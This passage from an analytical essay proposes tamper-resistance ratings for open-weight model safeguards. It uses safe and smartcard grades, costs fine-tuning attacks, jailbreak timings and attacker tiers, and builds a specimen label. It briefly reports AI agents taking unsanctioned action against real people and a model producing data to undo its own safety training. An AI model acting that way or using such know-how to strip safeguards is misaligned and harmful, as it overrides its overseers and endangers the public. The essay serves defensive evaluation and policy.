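where S is the safeguarded model's score before the attack, A is its score afterwards, and U is the score of an unprotected model. R is 0 if the attack achieved nothing and 1 if it restored everything. TAR's average biosecurity result gives R = (35.2 − 28.1) / (70.5 − 28.1), or about 0.17.

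The safeguard might count as broken when R reaches 0.5 and the model keeps at least 90% of its general ability (TamperBench's limit). The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, like the size of the hole in a safe test. Using the same threshold in every laboratory matters more than its exact value.

Few developers would train a second frontier model without the filter just to measure U, so testers would usually have to substitute another model of similar ability. The rating also needs the raw protocol score, because R does not measure absolute danger. If the unprotected model could barely write a protocol, a model that fully recovered its ability could barely write one either.

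### Testing without making a dangerous model

The laboratory has to try to build the model that the safeguard is supposed to prevent. The easiest precaution is to test with proxy knowledge. WMDP contains questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves, so a model that relearns the answers would be of little use as a weapon.

Alternatively, the developer could filter out a harmless subject of similar size, such as the diseases of aquarium fish, and measure how much effort it takes to restore the model's knowledge of it. Anyone could then publish and repeat the whole test. But nobody knows whether a model relearns fish diseases as easily as human ones, so the result would need checking against at least a few tests on the real subject.

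Those tests require a secure laboratory, especially if they take place before release. The tampered copy is most worth stealing when the safeguard is strong. If tampering costs $100, a thief can wait for the release and do it at home, but if it costs $1 million, stealing the laboratory's copy may be the cheapest option. A tampered model can also cause harm outside the laboratory without being stolen. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A tampered model that only answers written questions on an isolated computer has much less opportunity to do this.

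### Converting steps into cost

The number of operations needed for fine-tuning is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text, counted again each time the text is reused. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights.

The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A data-centre processor running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in just under nine hours. The attack actually took about 34 processor-hours, so the real speed was about a quarter of the assumed one.

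At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the nine hours would cost about $26 and the 34 hours about $102. The forum post's estimate of $200 for a similar attack implies a rate of nearly $6 an hour. The computation is cheap at either rate. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. The defenders' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, roughly 85 times the attack's processor time.

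A count of steps conceals most of this. The following invented attacks all last 1,000 steps, and the costs assume 10^14 operations a second and $3 an hour:

| Parameters | Tokens per step | Operations | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 4 minutes | $0.20 |
| 7 billion | 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 3.5 hours | $10.50 |
| 70 billion | 100,000 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 117 hours | $350 |

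The third attack costs 1,750 times as much as the first. A rating should therefore state the number of operations, which does not depend on the rental market, together with a price and its date.

These costs are for one run. A search of 40 runs, each as long as the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take 1,360 processor-hours, or about $4,100 at the same price. The rating should give the cost of the search and the cost of a single run separately.

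### Data and expert time

Data can cost far more than computation. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models using papers that experts had already labelled as relevant to biological risk. WMDP and its accompanying texts cost at least $200,000, roughly 2,000 times the assumed cost of the computation. Part of that money paid for the exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Still, an attacker might spend nearly the whole budget assembling the papers, or almost nothing if they found a ready-made collection.

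The data an attacker needs to fine-tune a biological model may already be public. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune such a model on new data, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. A rating should state where the testers got their data and what an outsider would have to pay for similar data.

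Expert time is harder to price. AISI records how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak for a hosted model. In two tests on biological misuse six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes for the earlier system to more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI speaker said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the team more recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

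Hours are easy to understand and measure something attackers have little of, but the factor of 40 compares different kinds of work. In smartcard terms, the 10 minutes were mostly exploitation, spent finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the seven hours were mostly identification, because they included inventing a new attack. The figures also come from a single, unusually skilled team. AISI expects a novice to take far longer but does not estimate how much longer.

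A rating in expert hours would give very low grades to refusals in open-weight models, because AISI's experts defeat them very quickly. It would be more informative for models trained on filtered data, because an attacker has to find texts, judge their quality and check what the model has learned. Time when the machine runs unattended should count as computation.

### RAND's attackers as tiers

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five categories of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how developers can prevent the theft of unreleased models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused them unchanged. Each category is an upper limit on one operation:

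| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, leading state institutions | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

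RAND's limits on people, time and money would suit a rating for tampering quite well, because they are concrete enough for a laboratory to imitate the first two categories of attacker and perhaps part of the third. RAND also distinguishes attackers by their hacking infrastructure and their access to the developer's organisation, but someone who has downloaded the weights needs neither. The expertise it specifies is mostly in information security, whereas tampering with a filtered model requires knowledge of machine learning and perhaps virology.

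A single scale also assumes that an attacker who is stronger in one respect is at least as strong in the others. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't fit that assumption. Its computation was within an amateur's budget of $1,000, but an attacker who had to pay $200,000 for papers would belong in OC3. For someone who already had the papers, the same attack could fall two tiers lower. This is a good reason to give each tier a separate data budget.

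The top tier may also be irrelevant because a government prepared to spend $1 billion would have little need to break somebody else's safeguard. It could probably train a model like GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra for itself, since RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. RAND's experts also agreed much more about the abilities of the three lower categories than about the two higher ones. A first version of the rating could therefore reasonably stop at OC3.

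Counting people will become less informative as AI systems do more of the work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in every completed run, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a badly configured router made the start easier than intended. Breaking into a network is also a different task from tampering with weights.

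Even so, $168 is well within the amateur's budget, and the work included designing experiments and building tools. GovAI lists helping people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models as one way language models are changing biological risk. Each tier should therefore specify which AI assistants the attacker may use, with a date, as UL lists the tools for each class of safe.

### What failed attacks can prove

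If 40 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be several per cent. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p at which 40 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p is about 7.2%.

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 7.5%. Forty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 7.2%, at which an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 53% chance of at least one success.

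To bring the limit down to 1%, the laboratory would need 299 failures and no successes. At 34 processor-hours per run and the assumed price, that would cost about $30,000. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which might reduce the cost.

The calculation holds only for attacks that the laboratory draws independently from the same family. The 7.2% limit doesn't strictly apply to TamperBench's 40 trials, because earlier results determine the settings of later trials. A laboratory could draw attacks at random to calculate the statistical limit and also search for the worst case.

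FAR.AI's tests of hosted models show how much the choice of attack family can matter. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from more than 60 published techniques and ran another 500 with expert guidance. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random attacks produced 18 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones 231. If each attack counts at most once, the success rates were 1.8% and 46%. At the lower rate, a tester who ran only 40 random attacks would have had a 48% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks.

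For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where every attack failed, the upper limits are about 0.3% for the random attacks and 0.6% for the expert-guided ones. The 0.6% limit is higher but more useful, because a serious attacker would resemble the expert more than the random search. Neither limit applies to techniques outside the 60.

Picking the worst result from a search introduces a smaller error in the other direction. If 40 tampered copies all have a true harmfulness of 0.50 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.03, the highest of the 40 readings would average about 0.56. The laboratory can correct this by retesting the worst copy with new questions. It should not average away real differences between copies, such as those caused by the random seed.

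The number of attackers also matters. RAND estimates feasibility for a single operation and notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64%, and any group that succeeded could share the altered weights.

### A specimen label

A label's wording must closely match what was tested. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports a narrower claim about how a fairly small model scored on exam questions after particular training attempts.

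The label below is for an invented model, Larch 7B, whose developer filtered virology out of its training data. All its figures are invented too.

| Line on the label | What it claims | What it does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Model:** Larch 7B, release 1.0 | The laboratory tested this exact file | Anything about larger Larch models, later releases or altered copies |
| **Withheld capability:** planning and troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses | The model lacked this ability at release | Safety in chemistry, hacking or other areas of biology |
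| **Attacker:** two machine-learning engineers and a virologist for six weeks, with commercial AI assistants of December 2026 | The team spent 18 person-weeks | Resistance to a larger team or better assistants |
| **Computation:** 100 runs of 34 processor-hours, about $10,200 at $3 an hour | This was the cost of the whole search | Resistance to longer runs |
| **Data:** 300 million tokens of published papers, about $150,000 to assemble | An outsider starting from nothing would pay roughly this much | The same cost for someone who finds a ready-made collection |
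| **Failure:** half of the missing protocol score regained, with 90% of general ability kept | The laboratory fixed this threshold before testing | That a smaller recovery is harmless |
| **Result without supplied texts:** no failure in 60 random runs or 40 search runs; highest recovery 31% | At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of attacks drawn like the 60 would succeed | Any limit for other kinds of attack |
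| **Result with supplied texts:** failure after two days of expert work; one hour to repeat | The safeguard gives little protection against someone who already has the right papers | That a novice could find those papers or carry out the work |
| **Refusals:** removed in 15 minutes | A user can quickly make the model comply with harmful requests | That its answers would be accurate |
| **Test:** independent laboratory, suite version 3, December 2026; retest due December 2027 | The result was current on that date | Resistance to attacks published later |

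If the rating followed the smartcard rule and took the easiest successful attack, the overall grade would be two days of expert work, because the protected asset is help with laboratory work and the model gave that help once it had the papers. The developer would like to advertise the 100 failed runs, but they could set the grade only if the label defined the asset as knowledge stored in the weights. A health ministry worried about novices might reasonably care more about the failed runs, since a novice may not know which papers to look for.

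## Where the comparison fails

A safe's rating is useful partly because of conditions outside the test. Guards can arrive while the burglar is still drilling, and opening one safe does not open the next. A downloaded model lacks these conditions and several others. A better rating could account for some of these differences, but others would remain even if the laboratory's measurements were perfect.

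### Nobody interrupts the attack

A jeweller can compare how long a safe is rated to resist attack with how long guards need to arrive. When someone tampers with a downloaded model, no alarm goes off and no guards come, so by that test no amount of resistance is enough.

Even in a shop without an alarm, a burglar has limited time to open a safe, because staff return when the shop reopens. A person tampering with an open-weight model has no such deadline and can save a half-finished attack and continue it next year. The attacker also runs little risk of discovery, since fine-tuning on a private computer makes none of the noise that European safe grades take into account. A safeguard that takes more hours to defeat therefore mainly adds to the attacker's effort and expense.

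The difficulty of breaking a safeguard still stops many people. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it, and well-resourced actors have data and computers comparable to those of the model's developer. A safeguard that takes a professional team six weeks to break would stop most people in the first two groups from breaking it themselves. Insurers who accept safes without alarms presumably also expect that most burglars couldn't open them.

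Running one of the largest models also takes more hardware than most individuals own, so Tse and colleagues expect this kind of misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a company in a permissive country could run a tampered model and sell access to customers, who would need only an account.

Delay can also help if other people use the time to prepare. Tse and colleagues include this in the release decision by weighing the model's capability, its likely attackers and the setting in which people will use it against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where companies check orders for synthetic DNA but not in one where they don't. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter DNA screening and for stronger cybersecurity standards at power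 grids and nuclear facilities. They also want specialist bodies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to exchange information with AI safety institutes.

These measures act at a later stage than the model's own safeguards. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order even if a tampered model helped the customer write it. Such measures are probably the closest equivalent an open-weight model can have to guards responding to a break-in, but they work only against harms that require someone to buy or build something that others can check.

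However, if a capable team starts on release day, a safeguard that takes six weeks to break gives society only about six weeks, while new screening rules would probably take years. A long delay is more likely when nobody who wants the result can afford the attack. The reply therefore works fairly well for expensive attacks but poorly for attacks that are merely slow.

### One break serves everyone

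Tse and colleagues note that someone who has tampered with a model can post the result, so a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. If an attack costs $1 million and 10,000 people download the altered weights, the attack costs $100 per user.

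Altered weights are much like a master key shared by every smartcard, since the next user only has to download and run them. Exploitation would therefore earn no points under the smartcard rule for such keys. The scores below are an original calculation, because ENISA wrote its points table for smartcards and has not applied it to models. They assume that the attacker needs only public information and a few copies of the file.

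| Factor | Most demanding attack | Points | Modest attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 | Under one week | 2 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 7 | Expert | 5 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Several bespoke types | 7 | Standard | 1 |
| Exploitation | Shared result | 0 | Shared result | 0 |
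| Total | | 20 | | 8 |

A score of 20 is at the top of the Basic band, and a score of 8 earns no rating. High resistance starts at 31, so a safeguard could withstand everything less demanding than the hardest attack in the table and still be 11 points short.

Even 20 is generous, because it is hard to think of an attack on a model that would need several types of bespoke equipment. ENISA also writes that an attack with bespoke equipment should count as at least Moderate, but a total of 20 falls below that. Without bespoke equipment, the highest total is 17 (6 for time, 7 for expertise and 4 for several kinds of specialized equipment), which is still Basic.

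A developer could try to raise the score by keeping the safeguard's design secret. If the attacker needs information that the developer restricts to teams with a strict need to know, the attack gains 6 points, for a total of 26, which is Moderate. If only a few individuals know the information, the attack gains 9 points instead, for a total of 29, which is still Moderate.

Keeping a safeguard's design secret adds points to its rating only if no easier attack works without knowledge of the design. Zloczower and colleagues used an attack that did not depend on how any of the six defences worked, so secrecy would have added no points in the runs where the attack succeeded without ruining the model. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims. If an employee leaked the design, the developer could not change it in the copies already downloaded.

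A safeguard could also reach High through the entry "not practical". For smartcards, this entry generally covers attacks that take longer than three to five years, a limit based on how often operators replace the cards. Nobody has to replace a downloaded model, so an evaluator would need another reason to rate a long attack "not practical".

Attackers may see no point in spending two years on a protected model if an equally capable model without safeguards is likely to appear within a year. The safeguard would then be rated High because attackers had a better option, and the public would be no safer.

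A rating could still be useful because somebody has to carry out the first attack before there is anything to post. When everyone shares the same file, the first attack is also the one the public should worry about most, so the identification score alone would be a reasonable measure. The totals above rate low partly because ENISA set the bands for the sum of two phases. A scale for models could use only identification points and have its own bands.

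Distribution also takes some effort, and websites could make it harder. Tse and colleagues see the sites that host models as a natural place for customer checks and monitoring. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have methods for identifying an altered model's original from its weights. A site could use these methods to look for tampered copies. But Casper and colleagues also write that hosting platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Removing a file from a popular site would deter casual users more than determined ones and would not affect anyone who already had a copy.

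Even with new bands and stricter websites, one successful attack could affect far more users of a model than of a safe. A burglar who breaks into one of a million safes gets only the contents of that safe, but the first successful attack on a model that a million people have downloaded can undo the safeguard for all of them.

### Released copies and falling costs

Estonia could block its flawed identity cards because a card is useful only while other computer systems accept it. An open-weight model works without such acceptance, so even if the developer publishes a corrected version or withdraws the model's certificate, an attacker can keep using the old file and has good reason to do so.

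The attack meanwhile becomes cheaper. If it costs C₀ at release and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it costs

C = C₀ / rᵗ.

The table applies this to an attack that costs $1 million at release. The yearly rates are assumptions. The last two columns use RAND's budgets for opportunistic professionals and amateurs.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Years until $10,000 | Years until $1,000 |
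|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $125,000 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Threefold | $37,000 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Tenfold | $1,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of three each year, an attack that only a crime syndicate could afford at release would be within an opportunistic professional's budget in just over four years. This estimate depends so heavily on the rate that a developer would need to measure it. A laboratory could do this by attacking the same file every year and recording the cost of the cheapest attack that works.

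The parts of the cost would probably fall at different speeds. On the invented label for Larch 7B, the attackers spent about $10,200 on computation and $150,000 on data. If the price of computation fell threefold each year, the same computation would cost about $380 after three years. The data might cost nearly as much as before until someone posted a suitable collection online, when its price would suddenly drop to almost nothing, which a smooth curve can't predict.

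How fast prices fall hardly matters for most current safeguards, because they are already cheap to break. Casper and colleagues write that an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Falling prices would matter only if developers built safeguards that were expensive to break.

A developer could allow for the fall in advance by demanding more resistance at release. Suppose the developer wants an attack to cost at least $100,000 after five years and expects a threefold fall each year. The attack would have to cost

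$100,000 × 3⁵ = $24.3 million

at release. Few laboratories could afford to test that directly, so they would have to extrapolate from cheaper attacks, as smartcard evaluators do. The extrapolation would be much less reliable, because a smartcard evaluator can often measure how quickly the bytes of a key come out, whereas a model may resist for thousands of steps and then give way quickly.

The developer can also delay publishing the weights, a step it can't undo. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this in 2026 with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write this account, but the procedure is sensible because it gives testers time to find a weakness while the developer can still fix it. Once the weights are public, though,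 the developer is in the same position as any other open-weight developer.

Some technical methods would let the developer keep control for longer. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, so that neither part works alone. Other options are to lock the model to particular hardware, or to release it in encrypted form and have the developer encrypt each user's input. The encryption methods currently work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the hidden part of a split model.

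Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as intermediate steps because users cannot run the whole model independently. A developer who adopted one permanently would avoid the problem of recall, but only because the model would not be open-weight.

### Substitutes for the protected model

A burglar wants the diamonds in a particular safe, but someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't care which model provides it. Suppose that tampering with Larch costs about $160,000 in computation and data, while tampering with an equally capable model costs $500. The real barrier is the lower figure:

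barrier = min(cost of breaking this model, cost of the cheapest substitute).

A strong safe may send a burglar to the shop next door, which still benefits the safe's owner. A model's safeguards are meant to protect the public, who are no safer if the attacker switches to another model. If removing the safeguards from a comparable open-weight model costs $500, raising the cost of attacking the rated model above $500 adds little protection. The substitute will remain available because its weights are public too.

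Instead of replacing a filtered model, the attacker can also give it texts on the missing subject. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers on the web, and that the same may be true of models. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore be less useful than one that already knew the subject, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

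OpenAI examined both possibilities before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. In RAND's terms, this attacker has at least the budget of a crime syndicate.

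Wallace and colleagues reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then compared the tampered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level in biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the tampered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the tampered model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, with web access. The extra training made little difference in hacking. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3.

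Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without web access. If they were right, a much stronger safeguard on gpt-oss would have done little for public safety at the time, because an attacker could have downloaded another model instead.

OpenAI did not give the competing models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. That strengthens its conclusion about gpt-oss. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the comparison was valid only for the models available in mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of assessment a moving target, made without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

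Comparing each model only with those already available can also let risk rise gradually. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say its release adds little, yet after ten releases the best score is 70. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

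The argument that attackers can switch to a substitute is weakest for the most capable model, which has no equal. A strong safeguard on that model could keep a new ability out of attackers' hands until a competitor caught up. Tse and colleagues would therefore require the most intensive testing for an open-weight model more capable than the best closed models, and only light testing for one well below them.

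Several developers could also raise the barrier together. If five comparable models cost $500, $800, $2,000, $5,000 and $160,000 to break, the barrier is $500, and strengthening the $160,000 model would not raise it. Strengthening the weakest model would raise it to $800. Ratings would show which model most needed the work, but a developer in another country could ignore them, and the weak models already released would remain available.

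An attacker could also use a closed model instead of an open-weight one. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of o3 as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from a closed service. A real attacker might approach that limit by jailbreaking the service or by dividing a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. If this is easier than tampering with an open-weight model, it determines how hard it is to get harmful help for now. The operator of the closed service can repair the weakness, and the resistance of open-weight models would then matter again.

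### Attackers with AI assistants

A burglar with a better drill works faster but still has to know where to drill. An AI assistant can do some of the expert's thinking as well as the work, as in the $168 attack on a simulated company network.

AI has already done some of the work of preparing attacks on models. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to produce part of the biology training material. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a model generated the harmful examples needed to undo its own safety training, so the attacker did not have to collect them.

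This evidence does not show that a novice with an assistant could break a strong safeguard. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But their work dates from 2025, and assistants have improved considerably since.

An AI assistant would also lower the smartcard scores. A subscription to an AI service would count only as standard equipment under ENISA's price bands. If an assistant allowed a layman to carry out the most demanding attack, that attack would lose its 7 points for expertise and its total would fall from 20 to 13, which is too low for any rating. The modest attack's score would fall from 8 to 3.

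The best reply to this difference is that the testing laboratory can use the same assistants as the attackers. If an assistant can set up and run an attack overnight, a laboratory that could once make only 40 attempts might now make several hundred. The rating would then better reflect what attackers could achieve on the day of the test. But attackers can keep trying for years after the test, so a rating made with the assistants of December 2026 is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an attack using those of December 2028.

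The companies that run the best AI assistants can also watch for misuse. Someone who asks a closed model to help remove a virology safeguard may be refused or lose their account. This restores some of the protection a guard would provide, although the request could be hard to distinguish from ordinary research on model safety.

An attacker could avoid that guard by using an open-weight assistant. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, days before the planned release of its weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker who wanted privacy would therefore have had to accept a weaker assistant.

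Monitoring by closed providers may not hold back private attackers for long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the same gap applies to the skills needed for tampering, a private attacker would have to wait 6 to 12 months for an open-weight model that has them.

### What a better rating could repair

A rating could account for shared breaks by reporting only how hard the first successful attack was, without adding points for repeating it. The Larch label already allows for AI assistants by giving the dates of the ones the testers used and scheduling a retest.

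The label needs an extra line for substitutes. For Larch it might read, "Cheapest comparable model without this protection: $500, December 2026." A health ministry could then see that most of the $160,000 added no protection. The line would be hard to fill in, because the laboratory would have to test other developers' models and decide which ones were comparable. The figure would also need frequent updates. Still, an approximate figure would be better than letting readers assume there was no substitute.

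Attacks on a model's safeguards get easier over time, and retesting can only partly address this. Annual retests could show when amateurs had become able to carry out an attack, and DNA synthesis companies or network operators could then tighten their own checks. They would have to do so without the developer's help, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

The owner of an ageing safe can add an alarm or move the contents to a better safe. However a rating is worded, the developer of an open-weight model can't guard or recall the weights once they are released. The developer can act on the rating only before release, so the decision has to account for attackers in later years as well as those in the laboratory.
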